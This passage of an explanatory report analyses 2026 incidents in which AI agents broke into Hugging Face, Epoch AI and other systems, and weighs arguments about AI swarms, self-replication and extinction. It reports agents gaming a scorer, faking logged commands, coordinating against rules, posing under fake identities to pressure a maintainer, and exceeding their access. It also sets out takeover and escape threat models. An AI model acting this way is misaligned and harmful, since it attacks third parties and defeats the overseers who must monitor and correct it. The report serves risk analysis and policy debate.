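Many tasks in ExploitGym are impossible, although its designers didn't intend this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had been trained to keep going, and had days to work, tended to look for another way to pass.

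The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report explains the attack more simply, as a search for the solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents could already get the answers.

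The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so they could have passed by submitting it. Instead, they spent days on an attack that brought them no closer to fooling the check they had assumed was there.

One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the rest. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although METR says they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. A human conspiracy of that size would have had to recruit hundreds of people and worry about informers, whereas nearly all of these agents ran the same model and most joined within hours. But METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted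 them.

The investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on its questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR's three investigators couldn't read the about 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call these limits "terrifying".

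METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems inconsistent with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts.

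### A contained accident or a warning

Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, thinks the danger is easy to overstate. He told ABC News that the 2026 break-ins were a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way" (ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026)). In his view, people gave the AI a task and an insecure test environment, and it found a security hole. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

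Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace passwords, but nobody died and its public site kept its content. The cost seems very unlikely to come anywhere near the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Using hundreds of agents deepened the attack on one company but did not produce hundreds of victims. The models also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the episode by shutting them down.

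Jason Hausenloy, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, draws the opposite lesson. If a technically skilled company like Hugging Face can't keep these models out, he asks, "what about a rural hospital or energy grid"? OpenAI also treats the case as a warning. It expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat for enterprise organizations".

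Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further at a conference in November. He said that OpenAI's agents had taken control of "a large part of OpenAI as well" and that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That "large part" may be an exaggeration, because OpenAI says the agents controlled research infrastructure and didn't affect its products. But Russell is right that this was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because for days the company didn't know what its own agents were doing.

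The small amount of damage doesn't show that the agents couldn't have done more. They were looking for information about a scorer and had no reason to destroy anything. METR did not set out to assess whether they would have been willing to cause more serious harm. With the same access, an attacker who wanted to do damage could have deleted data or tried to alter models that other companies download. Altered models would matter more for society because many developers depend on Hugging Face. The agents did open a draft change to the company's private source code, but somebody closed it before it reached any product.

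Hugging Face's defences were only part of what limited the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the following day, so nobody knows how far the full group would have got in the meantime.

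Hausenloy's question about hospitals is mostly about access. Agents that can break into Hugging Face can probably break into many hospitals too. How much harm follows depends on whether doctors can treat patients without computers, how many hospitals fail at the same time, and how soon they restore their systems. The breach should raise estimates of how easily agents can break into a company, but it provides almost no evidence about these three factors, so it is a much weaker reason to raise estimates of the harm to a country.

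### Live tests and simulated networks

In tests that July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. These figures come from *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site.

In one case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted code to a software project, and the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, rejected it. The agent then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. ABC News reports that it also hacked into a system without permission and tried to hide what it had done.

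Maintainers are attractive targets because one person's approval in a widely used project can affect thousands of companies. Such an attack can still fail, as it did in this case when a person reviewed the code and rejected it. But a maintainer who would ignore one stranger may give in to five apparent users who all want the same change, and one agent can pose as all five with almost no effort.

The Institute also has a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is strong evidence that models can carry out a long attack without a person choosing each step. That matters because many attacks fail when one step goes wrong.

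But the range has no security staff trying to stop the attacker, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents after two days, whereas in the simulation they could have carried on. The simulated company also has no customers, patients or suppliers. The exercise ends when the model controls the network, so it can't test whether staff would switch to paper, whether other companies would suffer, or how long repairs would take.

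### Break-ins by other companies' agents

Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests that the company had wrongly left connected to the internet. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after getting internet access by mistake. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, partly because the invented target had the same web address as a real company.

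AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter article, reports a case that did not come from a hacking test, in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics database and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed this at the United Nations. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on September 10, three months after detecting the activity. A government can't respond to an intrusion it doesn't know about, so slow disclosure weakens the defence even when the harm is small.

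METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure counts cases under investigation, not successful break-ins. It is large enough to suggest that the Hugging Face incident wasn't isolated, but it is poor evidence of how serious a typical incident is.

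OpenAI argues that its test conditions made bad behaviour far more likely. In early experiments after the attack, it found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers normally use. This is the company's own result, however, and customers run far more agents than any single test does.

Outside attackers who use agents pose a different problem because they can choose the agents' aim. In September, Spain's data protection authority said it had received its first report of a breach blamed on an AI agent acting on its own. The agent changed personal records and gained access to invoices. The authority's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, said that one report from the affected organisation couldn't establish a trend, but called it a significant sign that such attacks were no longer just theoretical.

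### October and November 2026

On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a difficult mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, a company, had asked the agents for the official answers to problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours, and some posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

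As at OpenAI, the misbehaviour followed an impossible task and pressure to keep going. But Epoch noticed the activity, which was very conspicuous at more than three requests a second.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI wasn't sure why the agent had written them.

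Five days earlier, the FBI had warned that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate intrusions from the first scan to the theft of data, according to a USA Today report cited in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Unlike the Hugging Face intruders, who had no wish to do harm, the people using this tool want to steal.

The most alarming account of a hostile attack comes from David Kennedy, a former National Security Agency hacker who now helps companies respond to breaches. He told CNN that more than 30 types of AI agents had broken into one of his customers, stolen data and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified the story or named the company.

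If Kennedy is right, agents with a destructive aim have already done to one company what OpenAI's agents didn't try to do to Hugging Face. Whether such an attack could spread to many companies depends partly on how long victims take to notice it. In the four and a half hours before the first victim noticed anything, the same agents could have repeated the 14-minute attack about 19 times, or attacked many more companies in parallel. But they would have needed to start with working passwords and a usable flaw at every company, as they reportedly did at this one, and finding those could take much longer than 14 minutes.

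## Whether large numbers of AI copies close the gap

Skilled attackers have always been scarce, because people take decades to raise and train. An AI system is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run thousands of copies at once. The strongest argument that AI will enable attackers who can harm one target to harm very many depends on this difference, and it works even if no copy is cleverer than a capable person.

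### A population in a data centre

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, quantifies the argument. Karnofsky used to help run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report, and the podcast Clearer Thinking describes him as now working on safety policy at Anthropic. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities worked together against people, and leaves aside why they would want to.

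Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. With the computing used for training, the owner could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

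The number of AI copies that the training hardware could run at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that performed 10^30 operations in a year could run about 300 million copies, while hardware that performed them in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller population for a smaller model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. If we assume that each copy needs 10^13 operations a second, the same amount of computation could run about 300,000 copies continuously for a year. That is a thousandth of Karnofsky's number, but still more than almost any company's workforce.

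People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AI systems, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He expects them to behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and to act only when they have a real chance of winning, as rebels wait for the right time to start a revolution. Some might persuade or threaten people into providing property and servers. He calls this part of his argument "necessarily speculative". He also thinks that restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped system would have plenty of spare hardware to use and few competitors for it.

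However, the 300 million copies belong to whoever controls the hardware. An AI system that escapes from a developer takes a copy of itself but not the data centre. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for systems that people already run in huge numbers and trust with important work, and much weaker for an escaped system that starts with a few rented machines. It is also relevant to the danger of coups, since a company's leaders could use all the copies without any system having to escape.

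Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is harmless because it has no body. But the people on the other planet would have their own power stations and factories, whereas the copies would depend on ones their intended victims run, at least until robots could replace the workers.

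### What numbers do to a slow response

Copies can make many attempts before anyone reacts. As an illustration, with invented numbers,

harm before a response = copies × attempts per hour × hours of delay × success rate.

If 1,000 copies each make ten attempts an hour for 24 hours, and 90% of the attempts succeed, they achieve

1,000 × 10 × 24 × 0.9 = 216,000 successes.

A lone attacker with the same skill and speed would achieve 216. Defenders can influence all four factors, but different defenders control each one.

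| Change to the example | Who could bring it about | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 216,000 |
| Success rate falls to 45% | Targets that repair flaws and train staff | 108,000 |
| Each copy can make only one attempt an hour | Banks, email providers and others that limit requests | 21,600 |
| Only 100 copies can run | Model developers and cloud companies | 21,600 |
| Response comes after one hour | Whoever watches for attacks and can stop them | 9,000 |
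| Response comes after eight days | The same people, if they miss the signs | 1,728,000 |

The last delay is how long OpenAI took to notice a problem after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Delay varies the most of the four factors. A response can take anywhere from seconds to months, while the success rate in this example can rise only from 90% to 100%.

Delay matters even more if the number of copies is growing. If it doubles every six hours, the 1,000 copies become 16,000 by the end of the day and achieve about 1.17 million successes. Halving the delay to 12 hours reduces that by 80%, to about 234,000. With a fixed number of copies, halving the delay would only halve the harm.

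The formula assumes that the copies don't run out of suitable targets and that the response stops all of them at once. It also assumes that each attempt takes six minutes, which may be reasonable for trying a stolen password but not for an investment scam that takes weeks of conversation. The harm also depends on how much each victim loses. If each of the 216,000 successes cost the victim $20,699, the average loss in complaints to the FBI, the total would be about $4.5 billion. That is more than four times the property-loss threshold in California's law, but only about 0.015% of what the American economy produces in a year. So a large number of copies can exceed a legal threshold in a day and still leave the country functioning. To cause more harm than that, they would have to reach critical nodes or prevent the victims from recovering.

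### Copies that have to pay their own way

An AI system running without authorisation would have to find its own computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, outlined one way this could start in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, a September 2026 Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News. He described a system willing to bend rules to reach its goal, which could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer couldn't turn it off. It could then spread by hacking more machines or getting money.

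Whether such a population grows depends on its income, the price of hardware and how often somebody shuts copies down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a copy costs $2,000 a month to run, earns $3,000, and spends the surplus on running more copies. Every two copies then pay for one more, so the population grows by half each month. If companies and police shut down a tenth of the copies every month, 1,000 copies become about 37,000 in a year. If they shut down 40% every month, about 280 are left. Growth stops when they shut down a third each month, so defenders can end it without finding every copy.

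Income also limits how many copies can run. At $24,000 a year for each copy, all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025 would pay for about 870,000 copies, and human criminals would presumably keep some of that money. Honest work could pay for more, and running costs may fall a lot, but it's hard to see how crime alone could support anything like Karnofsky's 300 million.

Money may not be enough, either. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that advanced chips are scarce and that governments restrict their export. He thinks AI agents would need human help to get access to many more of them. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, says the same shortage limits criminals who use AI, and he expects the danger to arrive only when they have enough dedicated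 computing for long enough. This argument is good for the present but weaker in the longer run, because companies are building data centres as fast as they can and each new generation of chips does more work.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests some of the skills that an AI agent would need to operate independently. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The Institute concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers, for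 example, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because outside a test the nine failures might alert somebody. The groups also measured the skills separately, while a real agent would need to combine them. But in December 2025 the Institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones it tested. The 2025 conclusion is therefore no longer reliable. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show whether agents can now replicate themselves, since the agents gained extensive access but kept running on OpenAI's own computers.

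### Amodei's forecast of a botnet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, 2026, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. Dario Amodei's two main reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm with greater abilities and similar misalignment could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers that obey an attacker) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

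This claim is about what a swarm *could* do, so a year without such an attack wouldn't disprove it, since a capable swarm might never attempt one. Amodei had already described a similar idea in January, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz summarises as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and coordinate flawlessly.

Many security specialists didn't believe the forecast. Sabin (2026) collected several of their replies for Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any plot if they don't have to show how it would actually happen.

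Notch's complaint is fair. The break-in is evidence that agents can get access and work together, but Amodei's essay goes from there to the entire internet and barely explains the steps between. It doesn't explain why the botnet would persist once owners started wiping their machines and providers started disconnecting them. Amodei can see unreleased models that his critics can't, so his judgement deserves some weight. But he was arguing for a policy, and he gives readers no way to check his estimate of 6 to 12 months.

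The internet's variety is another obstacle. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that it consists of many networks joined by millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems. No single system controls them all, and engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of any part. This is a strong argument against a takeover of the whole internet but a weaker one against very large damage, because one weakness can affect millions of machines with different owners, as CrowdStrike's faulty update and the PHP2Shell flaws showed.

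Several specialists who doubt the takeover still expect serious harm. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and that he worries more about an industrial accident. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is generally sceptical of claims about AI, thinks an agent that got into a power station's systems could cut off one region. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel went further and told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. None of them offers a calculation either. Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could come true without his forecast about the entire internet, but that would take an attack at least twenty times as costly as NotPetya.

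### The cost of running a swarm

An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on the victims' machines and electricity. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and computing power, a dependence he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Anthropic has seen several attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. An open model lets an attacker avoid a developer's monitoring, but the attacker still has to pay for the computing.

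AI agents are more constrained than the programs they write, because a worm written in ordinary code needs no model while it spreads. A thousand copies working for a week might be enough to produce such a worm, which would then spread by itself, so the copies wouldn't have to attack each target separately. The attacker would give up some flexibility, because ordinary code like NotPetya's can't adapt to something unexpected. Researchers at Calif, a security company, used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. One company runs WeChat and can repair it for everybody, so a worm like this would have to do its damage quickly.

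### Copies that fail together

Large numbers help most when each copy succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each copy then has a 1% chance of completing a step in an attack, the probability that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%. But copies of the same model have the same knowledge and many of the same habits, so 1,000 copies do no better than one if they all fail for the same reason, such as not understanding a particular machine.

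The Hugging Face agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is an example of a shared fault, since apparently none of them corrected it for the rest. A human group of that size would probably have included some people who doubted the plan and tested the assumption. Similar behaviour among copies also helps defenders, who may be able to recognise the whole swarm after studying a few members.

This protection is limited because copies can start from different instructions and an attacker can mix several models. Shared habits probably also made the July agents easy to recruit. Similarity makes a swarm both more united and more fragile, and which effect matters more depends on whether its plan happens to be good.

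Defenders can run copies too, and for now they have far more chips than any attacker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he proposes laws, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

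Karnofsky rejects the hope that AI in many hands would create a balance of power. He argues that if AI systems share goals that differ from people's, the defenders' systems may join the attackers. That would be disastrous, but it requires systems from competing developers to have compatible goals and trust one another, whereas nearly all the agents in July ran a single model. A more ordinary difficulty is that defenders have to act on their AI's findings. Many administrators were slow to install the fix for PHP2Shell, and a model better at finding flaws would not have installed it.

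### Capability and power

The argument from copies assumes that capability by itself brings power, which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor dispute in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but people today have much more power because of tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a more capable AI system gains power only to the extent that people give it resources and authority or fail to stop it from taking them, and people can also use AI to increase their own power.

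They also think AI will spread slowly through the areas where mistakes are most dangerous. It takes time for organisations to change how they work and for regulators to approve new systems, so use in these areas lags decades behind what the technology can do. They warn that exam and benchmark results are a poor guide to real-world effects.

If they are right, 300 million copies wouldn't be equivalent to 300 million people with jobs, bank accounts, votes and physical access to buildings. The copies would have to get each of these from somebody, who could often take it back. Karnofsky leaves this out when he compares populations, although he tries to explain how the copies would get power with a story in which companies gradually hand over robots and decisions. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how much people will hand over before they know whether the systems are trustworthy.

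*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies, and that continuity wouldn't make it normal. It also warns against slowing down defensive uses of AI while adversaries speed up their attacks. This warning exposes a weakness in the reassurance, because a hospital may need years to approve an AI system for its own network, while a criminal who wants to use one against the hospital needs nobody's approval. Slow adoption keeps AI away from the controls of dangerous equipment, but it can leave the people who run that equipment without the tools to respond to an attack within minutes.

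## RAND's test of whether AI could cause extinction

Some people who build AI think it could soon kill everyone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). People who give such estimates rarely explain how 8.3 billion people would die. A team at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, had looked for an explanation the year before in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon.

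### The question and the method

Vermeer describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left aside whether any AI would have that goal. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They tried to disprove this by examining three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

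The RAND team counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, because it wanted to take extinction seriously. This made the question narrow but clear, since researchers can compare the number of warheads in the world with the number of places where people live, whereas "collapse" has no agreed end point.

In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Vermeer calls forecasts like Hubinger's "prophecies" that rest on assumptions nobody can test. His complaint is reasonable, and his team's hypothesis is at least open to refutation. But the word "conclusively" makes it hard to refute, since a scenario that would probably work might still not be conclusive. Failing to find a convincing scenario among three dangers also doesn't rule one out elsewhere. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects that the team gave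 no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

Vermeer points out that if a pathogen killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would survive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

| Share of people killed | Survivors, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
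| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 |

The last row is about at the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction. Even a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about as many survivors as Germany has inhabitants. Each further reduction is also likely to be harder than the one before, because the remaining survivors would be people on remote islands or at polar stations, and those who isolated themselves in time.

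To cause extinction, an attacker has to reach every community that could carry on, because humanity survives if even one of them does. This partly reverses the advantage attackers are often said to have, which is that they need only one method that works while defenders have to block them all. If there are 1,000 such communities and each independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%. The same calculation favors an attacker who runs 1,000 independent copies of an AI, if each copy has a 1% chance of succeeding and only one needs to.

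It also fails in the same way. If all the communities share a weakness, they may die together, and the chance that any survives could be as low as 1%. The three scenarios differ greatly in how much they depend on weaknesses that everybody shares.

### Nuclear war

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the RAND team considered that AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, using propaganda about an adversary or false technical data. Or it might get into the control systems without permission. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team thought strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if governments let AI into the chain of decisions.

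Killing everyone with nuclear weapons would be harder than getting them launched. The world's nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everywhere people live or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Vermeer writes that even if an AI chose the targets that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be "cataclysmic", but he expects some people to survive, and the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

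Of the three conclusions, the one about nuclear weapons depends least on how capable AI becomes, because a more capable AI would still have the same warheads. But it depends on estimates of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, and nobody has been able to check those estimates against a real war.

### Pathogens

The team couldn't determine whether the second scenario, the release of engineered pathogens, could cause extinction. No natural plague has come close to wiping out humanity, but the team thought that engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. Someone would first have to complete every stage from obtaining or designing an organism to releasing it, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed at several of those stages.

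The authors think the main obstacle would come later in the pandemic. Some communities would inevitably isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them and infect them or kill them in some other way. By then, the pandemic would also be killing the workers who keep power stations and data centres running. The authors expect that the infrastructure AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down", so the AI would lose most of its abilities just as the hardest part of its task began. They could not tell whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

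More recent arguments are mostly about the earlier stages. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, says that a much smarter system could trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares thinks it might not need the scientist if it had an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Xing's point is strong for systems that can only give advice, but weaker for a future system that could run thousands of its own experiments. Even if Larsen and Soares are right, the virus would still have to reach the people who had cut themselves off.

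General-purpose robots could weaken that last protection, because they could maintain the machines and look for survivors. In another paper, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it says good security practice could reduce the danger.

### Deliberate climate change

Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team concluded that enough of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That would take a huge amount, though less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year.

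Living all over the planet wouldn't protect people in this scenario, because everyone depends on the same atmosphere. The authors therefore called it a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. A group of people could in principle do the same thing, so the scenario shows the danger of the gases more than the danger of AI.

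The obstacle in this case is keeping the plan secret. An AI would have to direct chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose from international monitoring until it was too late to act. Production on that scale needs raw materials, workers and storage, all of which outsiders can notice.

The authors also pointed out that a capable attacker might use several methods together, so that one could kill people who had survived another. Three methods that each fall short might be enough in combination, so studying each scenario separately gives less reassurance. The methods could also interfere with each other. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the factories and power stations that the AI needed for the rest of its plan.

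### What such an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and keep working without people to maintain it

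Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems scheme and deceive.

The list also shows that governments should watch how often AI systems deceive their testers, which weapons and industrial systems AI can reach, and how long a power station or data centre could run without staff. The last is probably the easiest to track, because nobody can automate the world's power stations in secret. Deception is much harder to measure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds self-preservation and autonomous replication to the warning signs, but finds that governments have no common framework for interpreting these signs and that models may behave differently during tests.

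The first item on the list is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for those scenarios. But people have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, often by taking over their habitats. An AI that filled the planet with its own factories could do the same to people, whatever its objective was. It would already have to be so powerful that nobody could stop it from building them.

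### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks extinction would most likely begin with such a loss of control. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it points out that conquerors seldom kill the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 7,800 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to do this and could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in past genocides.

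The argument removes most of the obstacles that the RAND team relied on.

| Obstacle | For an AI without control | For an AI with lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | It has to hide until the plan has worked | Nobody is able to stop it |
| Isolated survivors | It has to find them while its own systems fail | It can search for centuries |
| Maintenance | Killing people destroys its support | It can keep workers until robots replace them |
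| A reason to kill everyone | Needed, unless people die as a side effect | Needed, unless people die as a side effect |

An AI whose position was secure might have no reason to kill anybody. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions speculation that AI systems might keep people as pets, or that people might gradually lose the ability to decide their own future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted, even though humanity would not be extinct.

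Rotterdam is a poor example of how easily an AI could take control in the first place. The German army was already in the country and threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch government carried on from London, and allied armies ended the occupation five years later. German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times as large a share of the population, and Britain went on fighting. Whether a country gives in depends less on the number of deaths than on whether people think they can still win, much as officers' decisions to join a coup depend on whether they think it will succeed. An AI would have to make resistance look hopeless in every powerful country, including several with nuclear weapons, so the world's division into many states gives some protection against conquest too.

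Still, the Observatory has found a real gap in the report. Humanity's large numbers and its presence on remote islands make it hard to kill everyone, but they do little to stop a population from losing power over its government, army or economy. One commenter defended the RAND team by saying it had deliberately chosen a narrow question. That defence is fair, but because the question was narrow, the report can't support a general conclusion that AI is unlikely to lead to extinction.

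The reply doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either. It briefly suggests that an AI might gain control by manipulating people through the media, breaking into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and hiring people to do what it can't do itself. The Observatory admits that this is speculative. Its argument moves the difficulty from killing people to taking control, the disempowerment step that Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%. For that step, evidence about whether people can notice and reverse a loss of control matters much more than the number of warheads.

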